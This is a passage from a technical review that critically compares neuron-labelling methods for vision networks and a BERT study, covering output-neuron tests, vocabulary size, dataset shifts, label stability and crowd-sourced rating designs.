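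If the dog and bird counts come from the same run as the 46.2%, CLIP-Dissect named 394 of the other 823 neurons correctly, or 48%, which is only about ten points higher than its accuracy on dogs and birds. The comparison is rough because most of the other classes are also missing from CIFAR-100, but it suggests that the absence of a whole animal group explains only a small part of the fall from 95%.

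However, a correct label obtained this way is hard for a person to check, because the neuron's top images don't show what the label describes.

### The size of the vocabulary

In ordinary use, nobody gives the method a list that contains the right answers, so Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test with lists of common English words. With the ImageNet validation images, the mpnet similarity between labels and class names was 0.42 for a list of 3,000 words, 0.47 for 10,000 and 0.53 for 20,000. It was 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names. Much of the increase from 0.53 to 0.97 is unavoidable, since a list of single words has no entry for "great white heron".

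With 20,000 words, exchanging the validation images for CIFAR-100 lowers the similarity from 0.53 to 0.37. Keeping the validation images but cutting the word list to 3,000 lowers it to 0.42, a drop about two thirds as large. For a network trained on an unfamiliar subject, a poor word list could therefore do nearly as much harm as poor images, and it is much easier to fix.

Even with CIFAR-100 as the probing images, CLIP-Dissect's labels were closer to the class names than those of Network Dissection (0.30) and MILAN (0.28). Network Dissection was unlikely to match the class names, because Broden lacks ImageNet's labels.

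### A network trained on scenes

Oikarinen and Weng also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using the 267 output neurons (of 365) whose class names appear in Broden. Both methods used Broden's images and concepts. CLIP-Dissect labelled 155 neurons correctly (58.05%) and Network Dissection 117 (43.82%), although the conditions favoured Network Dissection because it had access to human annotations of the images and CLIP-Dissect did not.

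CLIP-Dissect's scores of 58% on the Places365 network and 70.5% on the ImageNet network don't show that it does worse on scene networks, even though both tests used Broden's images. The ImageNet test offered 1,000 candidate labels, each correct for one neuron. The Places365 test offered roughly 1,200, most of them correct for no neuron, and many of these are near misses. For example, "bed" is a sensible label for a bedroom neuron but counts as wrong. The networks also differ in depth, and the Places365 test left out 98 classes because their names were missing from the candidate list. A fair comparison would give each network its own class names and probing images from its own training data.

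The Places365 labels score well on mpnet similarity, the softer measure, with 0.70 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.67 for Network Dissection. Both are well above the 0.53 for the ImageNet network with 20,000 common words, again because the exact answers were on the list of candidate labels.

### Free-text labels

DnD generates free-text descriptions, so accuracy is not a useful measure for it. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* compares it only with MILAN, the other free-text method, on the output neurons of the ImageNet ResNet-50. The mpnet similarity to the class names was 0.459 for DnD and 0.279 for MILAN, and the CLIP similarity was 0.760 for DnD and 0.708 for MILAN. BERTScore, a third measure of text similarity, was nearly the same for both (0.829 for DnD and 0.821 for MILAN).

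The DnD paper leaves out CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection because a fixed vocabulary can contain the class name or something close to it, which would be an unfair advantage. That reason is sound for a list of class names, but weaker for a list of common English words. The DnD and CLIP-Dissect papers appear to use the same test, since MILAN's two similarity scores are identical to four decimals in both. The simpler method, CLIP-Dissect, scored 0.526 on it with 20,000 common words, which is higher than DnD's score. CLIP-Dissect may have a different unfair advantage here, because a single word is more like a class name than a descriptive phrase is, even when both describe the neuron correctly.

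DnD's test covers one network, so it can't show whether the result carries over to scenes or to transformers.

### Output neurons of a transformer

The most recent of these tests includes a vision transformer. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, introduce a method called SIEVE and run it on the output neurons of three networks. SIEVE works in three stages:

1. It keeps only neurons with a clear preference. For each neuron it divides the 99th percentile of the activations by the median, and drops the neuron if the ratio is below a threshold, usually 10.
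2. It crops the 20 most activating images to the active region, sorts the crops into clusters, and uses CLIP to find the two best concepts for each cluster.
3. It generates images of each concept and measures how many of them push the neuron above the level that only 1% of the probing images reach. This share is the activation rate, and concepts with a low rate are discarded.

The ratio in the first stage could be a problem for a transformer's hidden neurons, whose median activation may be close to zero or negative. The paper mentions normalised activations, which may solve this.

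The table gives the CLIP similarity that Ji and colleagues measured between labels and class names. CLIP-Dissect and SIEVE used a list of 3,000 common words.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ResNet-18, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| SIEVE | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The first two columns nearly isolate the effect of architecture, because both networks have the same 1,000 correct labels and Ji and colleagues used the same probing images for both. None of the methods breaks down on the transformer. CLIP-Dissect loses 0.03, DnD and SIEVE lose about 0.01, and FALCON gains slightly. The Places365 column is a different test with different class names, so its near-tie with ImageNet is less informative.

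Differences in the second decimal place may not be reliable. With 3,000 common words on the ImageNet ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues report a score of 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect, while its own paper reports 0.746. This gap is unexplained and larger than the effect of the architecture. The claim that SIEVE "consistently achieves top performance" on Places365 is too strong, because CLIP-Dissect's labels with the word list are slightly closer to the class names on both similarity scores.

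SIEVE's advantage looks far larger on hidden neurons in the second-to-last layer, where Ji and colleagues compare average activation rates. SIEVE reaches 86.3% on the ImageNet ResNet-50 and 84.4% on the Places365 ResNet-18, compared with 57.9% and 56.9% for CLIP-Dissect. But the researchers calculate the average after discarding every label that scored below the initial mean, which is bound to raise it. The comparison is fair only if they also dropped the competitors' weakest labels, and they don't say whether they did. Without its verification stage, SIEVE reached 72.9% on the ResNet-50, which cuts its lead over CLIP-Dissect by about half.

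Ji and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 trained on EuroSAT satellite images, which image generators are less equipped to produce because they mostly depict things from ground level. The activation rate was lower than on Places365 for every method, falling from 56.9% to 43.2% for CLIP-Dissect and from 84.4% to 75.5% for SIEVE. CLIP similarity also fell, from 0.79 to 0.72 for CLIP-Dissect and from 0.78 to 0.74 for SIEVE. If CLIP similarity was measured on the output layer, as in the paper's other tests, it covers only ten neurons, one for each EuroSAT class. Because the network, the probing images and the correct labels all changed together, the experiment does not isolate the cause of the lower scores.

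### What output neurons leave out

Output neurons are easy to label because each is trained to respond to one named class. A hidden neuron has no such target and may have no simple label. Labelling 95% of output neurons correctly therefore shows that a method can find a label when one exists.

The tests also miss much of what changes between architectures. An output neuron produces one number per image, a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, which can be negative in both ResNets and transformers. ResNet channels and transformer coordinates differ in range and spatial layout only in the hidden layers. The small loss on ViT-B/16 is therefore encouraging for the output layer but weak evidence about the layers below.

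Oikarinen and Weng used the labels of neurons in the last hidden layer to guess which class the network had predicted. For each image, they took the label of the neuron that contributed most to the prediction and chose the class whose name was closest in meaning. The guess was right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. This ranking matches the one from output neurons, which is reassuring. The low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the labels are wrong, because the neuron that contributes most to "husky" may really detect snow.

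Another of their measurements supports the same conclusion. In the ImageNet ResNet-50, hidden neurons with larger weights to an output neuron tend to have labels closer to that output neuron's class name. The correlation is weak, 0.12 over all two million weights and 0.26 over the 50,000 largest, but random labels would produce no correlation.

### Hidden neurons and annotated images

Even when a neuron's correct label is unknown, a researcher can check whether the label a method gives it changes with the probing images. The neuron itself does not change, so a label that describes the neuron rather than the images should stay roughly the same.

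In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They labelled the layer once with each of two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both sets come with human annotations of objects and their parts. Of the layer's neurons, 123 passed the IoU cut-off of 0.04 with both sets.

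About half of these received very different labels. The main text counts 60 and the appendix 69. Some examples show the range:

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
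| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, since the count ignores neurons that passed the cut-off with only one of the two datasets.

The two labels may differ because these neurons are polysemantic. If neuron 239 responds to both pool tables and horses, both labels are correct and each dataset reveals only one of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that both labels had an IoU above 0.04 for only 7 of the 69 neurons. But a low score doesn't rule out that a neuron responds to both concepts. If Pascal has no annotated pool tables, "pool table" can't score there whatever the neuron responds to.

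Exchanging the images in this experiment also changes the candidate labels, because Network Dissection takes its vocabulary from the images' annotations. Some disagreements may arise only because the best label in one vocabulary is missing from the other. With CLIP-Dissect, one could exchange the images and keep the same vocabulary.

A second experiment in the same study avoids this problem by using TCAV, which looks for a concept's direction in a layer instead of labelling single neurons. A linear classifier learns to separate images with the concept from images without it, and its weights give the direction as a vector. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed one vector from each dataset for 32 concepts that both contain. The two vectors for a concept should be similar, but their average cosine similarity was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. It was 0.27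 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Each vector therefore detects the concept in its own dataset, but the two hardly resemble each other. This is possible because many different directions can separate the same images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, whereas ADE20k's show the whole room, so a classifier for "bed" could rely on sleeping cats in Pascal and on wardrobes in ADE20k. The low similarity suggests that each vector depends on what happens to surround the concept in its dataset, though it doesn't prove that either vector is wrong.

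Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing images that resemble the training images, and they offer a way to measure the resemblance. They replace the network's final layer with a new one, train it on the probing images to imitate the network's original predictions, and measure how often the two sets of predictions agree. Agreement was 75.7% with ADE20k, 63.7% with Pascal, and 89.3% for a bird classifier probed with test images from its own dataset. The new layer receives the same input as the original layer, so any disagreement must come from the images. Few labelling studies report such a figure, although it requires no concept annotations and would help readers judge how far to trust the labels.

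### The same problem in a language model

A year earlier, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers at Google, had described a similar effect in text. It studied BERT, a transformer language model, and treated each of the 768 coordinates of the summary vector in BERT's final layer as a neuron. ViT-B/16 has a summary vector of the same length, so these coordinates are close to what several studies call neurons in a vision transformer.

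"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" tested the model on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia passages, and online novels. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences all asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in one of the Wikipedia sets were about historical events and mostly began with a date. The top sentences from the novels described people pulling documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of somewhere. Anyone using only one of these three sources would have found a convincing label that did not fit the other two.

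To see how common this is, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Yet a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four sources. Random directions in BERT's space produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%).

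Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to two properties of the data. The four sources occupy separate regions of BERT's space, and a linear classifier can tell them apart with high accuracy. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic, whatever the direction represents. A few unusual sentences also rank highly for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 different neurons, although the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the outliers. Annotators probably added some patterns of their own, since some found far more than others.

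Some neurons do have a meaning that carries over between sources. The researchers divided each neuron's whole range of activations into fifths and counted how often common words occurred in each. In a single source, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the fifths for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. This happened in all four sources for 1.9% of pairs, which chance would almost never produce. The shared meaning shows up as gradual trends across the whole range and is hard to see in the top ten sentences, and most methods for labelling neurons in image models look only at the top activations.

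Some neurons may be less exposed to the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons in language models that help predict one particular next word, and argues that these should behave the same way in any text. It took each neuron's example texts from at least two parts of a very mixed collection, but concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. Output neurons of an image classifier also have a fixed function, which may be one reason their labels hold up fairly well when the images change.

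### Resampling a single probing set

A milder form of instability can arise within a single domain, because any probing set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind might have produced a different label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how large this effect can be.

They treat a labelling method as a search for the concept with the highest similarity to the neuron. The similarity on the probing images is an estimate of the true one, which would require infinitely many images from the same source. Their theorem limits the error for all candidate labels at once. If the similarity is AUC, then with probability at least 1 − δ no label's measured AUC is off by more than

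r = √( ln(2m ÷ δ) ÷ (2 · ρ · (1 − ρ) · n) )

where n is the number of probing images, m the number of candidate labels and ρ the share of images that show the concept. The label that wins on the sample is then at most 2r worse than the best one.

With 50,000 images, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.05 for a concept in 5% of the images. It rises to 0.33 for a concept in 0.1% of the images, which is the share of a single class in the ImageNet validation set. Since useful AUCs lie between 0.5 and 1, the guarantee is nearly useless for narrow concepts. The formula describes a worst case and real errors should be smaller, but Yan and colleagues confirmed in simulations that AUC is much less reliable for rare concepts than for common ones.

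This matters when ADE20k and Pascal are exchanged, because dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues. By the formula, an AUC for "dog" is about three times as uncertain on ADE20k, although ADE20k has nearly twice as many images. A neuron can therefore lose its "dog" label when ADE20k replaces Pascal simply because ADE20k has too few images of dogs to measure the AUC well.

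Plain accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, converges fastest in the simulations, but it can barely distinguish a rare concept that the neuron responds to from an unrelated one. In the paper's example, the neuron is active on 5% of all images and on 90% of those that show the concept. The accuracy is 0.951, while an unrelated concept of the same frequency would get 0.949.

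To measure stability, Yan and colleagues draw 100 new probing sets from the original one, picking images at random with replacement, and label each neuron once with each set. They report the shortest list of labels that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs, so a short list means a stable label. The procedure works with any labelling method, but the method must be run 100 times.

Yan and colleagues found that Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect on neurons of the ImageNet ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect's labels varied more and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", though it also found some concepts that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding" for neuron 89. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection benefits from using the location of the neuron's activity in the image. The vocabulary could also matter, because a list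 of thousands of English words contains many near-synonyms, and a switch between them counts as a new label even if the meaning hardly changes.

Stability in this sense does not show that a method is accurate. Network Dissection was the less accurate method on output neurons, and a method that labelled every neuron "object" would be perfectly stable. The resampled sets also contain only images from the original dataset, so the test cannot detect labels that change between datasets. For example, neuron 239 could be labelled "pool table" in all 100 samples of ADE20k and "horse" in all 100 samples of Pascal, and both labels would count as stable.

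## Comparisons with human descriptions and ratings

A hidden neuron has no class name to serve as its correct label, so many studies rely on people instead. Some compare a method's labels with people's own descriptions of the neurons, while others have people rate how well the labels fit the neurons.

### Seven networks described by people

MILAN's captioner learned from the MILANNOTATIONS dataset. According to *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, each annotator saw the 15 images that activate a neuron most, with the active regions highlighted, and summarised in one sentence what the regions showed. About 20,000 neurons each received descriptions from three annotators. The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and earned 8 cents for about 30 seconds of work.

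The neurons come from seven networks. Four are classifiers, two versions each of ResNet-152 and the early convolutional network AlexNet, with one version trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365. Two are versions of BigGAN, a convolutional network that generates images, with one trained on each dataset. The seventh is the DINO transformer, trained on ImageNet's images.

With this design, researchers can train the captioner on neurons from some networks and compare its descriptions of neurons in the other networks with those people wrote. MILAN's developers used BERTScore for the comparison. A language model turns each word of both texts into a vector that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so "tyres" counts as a partial match for "wheels".

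A correct description can still score low, because people may describe the same neuron in different words. For one neuron of the ImageNet ResNet-152, the three annotators wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three descriptions may fit the same images, but they have no words in common.

The table shows how well the annotators agreed with one another and how well MILAN agreed with them. In the "same network" column, MILAN trained on 90% of a network's neurons and labelled the other 10%. In the "other networks" column, it trained on six networks and labelled the seventh.

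| Network | Neurons | Agreement between annotators | MILAN, same network | MILAN, other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 1,152 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 1,376 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 3,904 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 3,904 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | 3,744 | 0.26 | 0.49 | – |
| BigGAN, Places365 | 4,992 | 0.24 | 0.52 | – |
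| DINO, ImageNet | 1,200 | 0.23 | – | 0.34 |

MILAN's descriptions match the annotators' descriptions more closely than the annotators' match each other. This doesn't mean that MILAN describes neurons better than people do. A captioner trained on thousands of descriptions learns typical wording, which is fairly close to everyone's, whereas any one person's wording is idiosyncratic.

The annotators' agreement also gives a rough idea of how easy each network is to describe. The four classifiers rank in the same order in the agreement and "same network" columns, with the Places365 ResNet-152 last in both. MILAN's score of 0.28 on that network is therefore probably due in part to neurons that people also find hard to describe.

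For three of the four classifiers, MILAN did about as well when trained on the other six networks as when trained on the classifier itself. The six networks supplied over 16,000 neurons as training examples, compared with at most 3,500 from the classifier itself. They also included the same architecture trained on the other dataset and other architectures trained on the same dataset, so little about the held-out classifier was new.

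DINO is the only transformer in the collection. Its score of 0.34 lies within the range for the held-out classifiers (0.31 to 0.38), which is the paper's best evidence that the captioner works on a new architecture. But DINO was trained on ImageNet images, so their subjects were not new to the captioner.

### Leaving out a whole architecture or dataset

Harder tests each remove every network of one kind from the captioner's training data. The table gives MILAN's score on each. The baseline is an average of the "same network" scores above, weighted by the number of neurons each network contributes.

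| Trained on | Tested on | Neurons tested | Score | Baseline | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 7,808 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 2,528 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Convolutional networks | DINO | 1,200 | 0.34 | – | – |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 10,272 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 8,800 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
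| Classifiers | BigGAN | 8,736 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | 10,336 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

Which transfer is hardest depends on whether difficulty is measured by the score itself or by the drop from the score MILAN gets when its captioner has trained on the target network. MILAN's developers call the transfer from BigGAN to classifiers the hardest because it has the lowest score, but classifier neurons score low even without transfer. The largest drop, from 0.51 to 0.34, is in the transfer from classifiers to BigGAN. Similarly, MILAN scores lower when it goes from AlexNet to ResNet-152 than from ResNet-152 to AlexNet, but its score drops less.

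MILAN's score falls by 0.12 when the training dataset changes from ImageNet to Places365, and by 0.08 in the reverse direction. The drops between the two convolutional architectures are 0.04 and 0.08. These results fit the expectation that new subjects reduce MILAN's performance more than a new architecture does.

These losses are only indicative, mainly because of BigGAN, whose neurons score high in the baseline and make up nearly half of the Places365 test and over two fifths of the ImageNet test. The paper gives one score per test, not one per network, so we can't tell which networks account for the loss. If the score for BigGAN's Places365 neurons fell from 0.52 to 0.27, for example, that would explain the whole drop from 0.42 to 0.30 even if the classifiers' scores stayed the same.

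The baseline also comes from small tests, with only 115 neurons for the ImageNet AlexNet. Its captioners each trained on at most about 4,500 neurons, whereas those in the two tests with a change of dataset trained on nearly 9,000 or more. The extra training data probably helped in those two tests, so changing the dataset could lower performance more than the table suggests.

Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) ran the same tests with two other captioners, their own DeViL and the existing ClipCap. DeViL trains a small network to turn image features into a prompt for a ready-made language model, which then writes the description. ClipCap works in a similar way. MILAN's scores in the comparison are identical to the original ones in all 13 tests, so Dani and colleagues probably copied the scores instead of running MILAN again.

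The newer captioners, ClipCap and DeViL, score slightly higher on average than MILAN, at 0.38 each against 0.36. On DINO, ClipCap scores 0.38 and DeViL 0.37, compared with 0.34 for MILAN. But a change of dataset lowers their scores as much as it lowers MILAN's. By the same weighted calculation, both lose between 0.10 and 0.13 in each direction. A shortage of words can hardly be the main reason for the loss, because a ready-made language model has a far larger vocabulary than MILAN's captioner could learn from its annotations.

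BERTScore may also be too insensitive to show changes. ClipCap and DeViL score almost the same on it (0.381 and 0.382), but DeViL scores 33.7 to ClipCap's 25.1 on CIDEr, a captioning metric that gives more weight to unusual words.

Oikarinen and Weng compared individual labels, rather than averages, from a MILAN trained on both datasets' networks and one trained only on Places365 networks. They marked each label as matching the neuron's top five images, too generic, or wrong. The comparison illustrates how the captioner fails on unfamiliar subjects, such as the spiders mentioned earlier, but the researchers made these judgements themselves and reported no error rate.

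### One word for every neuron

MILANNOTATIONS may not be a reliable benchmark. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* tested it on 103 neurons from the ImageNet ResNet-152. To reduce noise, the researchers used only neurons for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar. They compared the human descriptions with labels from three methods and with the word "depictions", a label that doesn't depend on the neuron.

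| Label | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| DnD | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| "depictions" for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| Another annotator's description | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

"Depictions" beats all three methods on all three measures. On mpnet similarity, it is twice as close to a human description as another person's description is. The measures don't even agree on the order of the methods, since DnD is ahead of the other two on CLIP similarity and BERTScore but last on mpnet. (The BERTScores are much higher than in MILAN's own tests, probably because MILAN's developers rescaled theirs so that unrelated texts score about zero.)

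The result covers only 103 neurons of one network, and in the last of the four layers tested, DnD scores higher than "depictions" on two of the three measures. "Depictions" also beat a version of MILAN that was at a disadvantage, because it had trained only on neurons from Places365 networks and was labelling unfamiliar ones. Using that version was sensible, because one trained on ImageNet networks would have been trained on the human descriptions of these neurons.

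Even so, the finding undermines the absolute scores on MILANNOTATIONS and any ranking of methods based on them. A method can score higher by giving vague labels, and MILAN's labels are often vague. After training on ImageNet networks, it used 271 different words to label 10,272 neurons of Places365 networks, averaging 2.2 words per label. Annotators used 1,970 different words for the 2,048 neurons in the last block of the Places365 ResNet-152 alone.

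The losses in the transfer tests are harder to dismiss. A constant label gets the same score on Places365 neurons whatever data the captioner was trained on, so vagueness alone can't explain why the score depends on the training data. The labels in these tests became less like the human descriptions in some way.

Part of the drop in score in a transfer test may come from losing familiar phrases rather than accuracy. A captioner trained on a network's own neurons also learns which phrases annotators tend to use for that network, and it can score well by repeating them. For the Places365 AlexNet, MILAN labelled 137 neurons with only 46 different words and scored 0.47. For the Places365 ResNet-152, it used 376 different words for 390 neurons and scored 0.28. Shuffling the labels among a network's neurons and scoring them again could test this explanation. If the score barely fell, the labels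 would contain little information about individual neurons.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* provides better evidence that MILAN's labels carry over, in an experiment that doesn't compare them with human descriptions. The researchers trained a new ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and wrote the class name in the corner of half the training images. Accuracy was 58.8% on test images with randomly chosen, usually wrong class names, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text.

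MILAN was not trained on this network. It used words such as "text" or "letter" to label 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Deleting 13 of these neurons raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. The same procedure raised it by less than one point when neurons were chosen without regard to their labels. The researchers used misleading images to decide how many neurons to delete, but the gain was still 3.1 points when they decided without them. The label "depictions" would have been useless here because it doesn't single out any neurons. However, the experiment covers only one easily recognised category, in a network much like those MILAN was trained on.

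### Ratings for an ImageNet and a Places365 network

Ratings avoid the problem of wording because people judge the label itself. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* reports a rating study on the ImageNet ResNet-50 and the Places365 ResNet-18. The researchers picked 200 random neurons from each of four layers of the ResNet-50 and 50 from each of four layers of the ResNet-18. Mechanical Turk workers saw a neuron's ten most activating images with one label from each of four methods. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each label described most of the images, then chose the best label.

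Three workers judged each neuron, giving 3,000 responses in all. The researchers discarded just over a quarter of them because the label the worker chose was not among those that worker had rated highest.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet: mean rating | Chosen as best | ResNet-18, Places365: mean rating | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
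| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| DnD | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

DnD has the highest mean rating on both networks, and its rating is practically the same on each. CLIP-Dissect is second on both, but its rating is 0.15 lower on the Places365 network. Network Dissection's rating is 0.19 higher there, which puts it above MILAN. Both differences are between two and three times their standard errors, so they are probably real, although the three ratings of each neuron are not independent.

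Network Dissection's gain makes sense because its concepts include most of the Places365 class names but lack ImageNet's. CLIP-Dissect's drop is harder to explain. The probing images were the same for both networks, the ImageNet validation set plus Broden, and they match the ResNet-50's training images more closely than the other network's. The networks also differ in depth, so the training dataset may not have caused either change.

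The choice of layer matters more than either of these changes. In a smaller test on the ResNet-50, DnD's average rating was 3.54 in the first of the four layers and 4.24 in the third. A study of only late layers could easily report better labels than a study of early ones, even with the same method and network.

DnD's large lead is partly due to the set-up. Workers saw the images that DnD had selected, and DnD's labels summarise captions of such images. DnD ranked images by the neuron's average activation over each image. The researchers concede that ranking by peak activation would probably have been better for MILAN, which describes the most active regions. The set-up was the same for both networks, so it affects the comparison between methods more than the comparison between networks.

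The same paper shows labels for random neurons of a ViT-B/16. These labels seemed good overall to the researchers, and better than CLIP-Dissect's, but the workers did not rate any transformer neurons.

Oikarinen and Weng also evaluated CLIP-Dissect's labels for 500 randomly chosen neurons and found that an average of 65.5% of the labels matched their neurons well. The average can't show how many of the other neurons have a good label that CLIP-Dissect missed, or whether that number differs between networks.

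### What the top images leave out

Raters who see only the top images can't tell whether a label is too broad or too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to huskies, weakly to other dogs and not at all to other animals. If its top ten images all show huskies, the labels "husky", "dog" and "animal" all describe them accurately. A rater can't tell from these images that cats don't activate the neuron, which counts against "animal", or that poodles activate it a little, which counts against "husky".

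A test in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* covers more of the range and needs no raters. For each class in another dataset, the researchers searched the last hidden layer of the ImageNet ResNet-50 for the neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the class name. They measured how well this neuron's activation separated images of the class from all others. The neurons found using DnD's labels had an average AUC of 0.70 on CIFAR-10, 0.74 on CIFAR-100 and 0.71 on Places365, compared with 0.59, 0.65 and 0.65 for those found using MILAN's labels.

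The AUC is computed over all the images in this test, so a label that is too broad or too narrow can lower it. The images come from outside ImageNet, so the test also measures whether the labels are accurate on other images. But the AUC also depends on the network, because a network trained on ImageNet may have no neuron for a given type of scene.

### Ratings that cover all activations

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead show raters 15 images at a time and ask them to select those that contain the labelled concept, such as "ground beetle". They score the label by the Pearson correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across the ImageNet validation set. In the husky example, pictures of cats would lower the score for "animal", and pictures of poodles would lower the score for "husky".

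Having three people check all 50,000 images would cost about $600 for a single label. A small random sample isn't a solution either. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 90 images has only a 9% chance of containing even one of them. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which draws the informative images more often and corrects for it afterwards:

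1. SigLIP, the CLIP-like model that also serves in simulation tests, estimates how likely each image is to show the concept.
2. For each image, the researchers multiply this estimate by the neuron's activation, after expressing both as standard deviations from their averages. The larger the product (ignoring its sign), the more likely they are to draw the image. A small constant gives every image some chance.
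3. Workers check the sampled images.
4. An image that was 100 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample counts only a hundredth as much in the correlation.

This needs about one-thirtieth as many ratings as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. For each label, two people rated each of 90 images, at a total cost of 72 cents.

The workers also make mistakes, and gave the wrong answer 13% of the time in a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard". For a rare concept, this error rate produces more false positives than true ones. Oikarinen and colleagues account for the errors with Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with a prior, the probability assumed before any rating that the image shows the concept.

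They report results for two priors. The first is 1% for every image. If both workers say the concept is present, its probability rises only to 31%. The second is SigLIP's estimate for the image. If that is 50%, two positive answers raise it to 98%. When the two workers disagree, their answers cancel out and the probability stays at the prior.

### Ratings for a ResNet and a transformer

The study compares five methods on 100 random neurons from each of two networks trained on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 neurons are channels at the end of the last block, and the ViT-B/16 neurons are MLP units in the last block, read from the summary vector. Several other studies label encoder-output coordinates instead of these MLP units.

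One of the methods, MAIA, is a language model that runs experiments on a neuron by viewing the images that activate it most, generating new images and editing existing ones. Linear Explanations had to use a single concept per neuron so that its labels were no more complex than the other methods' labels.

| Method | ResNet-50, 1% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, 1% prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
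|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| DnD | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Whether labels are worse on the ViT than on the ResNet-50 depends on the prior. All five methods score lower on the ViT with the 1% prior, but Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and MAIA score higher there with SigLIP's estimates. Some of these differences could be noise, since the standard errors are about 0.01 for the ResNet-50 and 0.02 for the ViT.

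DnD and INVERT, however, score lower on the ViT with either prior, and DnD's score falls by about half. The bug in DnD's cropping code on vision transformers might be one reason. INVERT's drop is harder to explain, because INVERT needs only one number per image.

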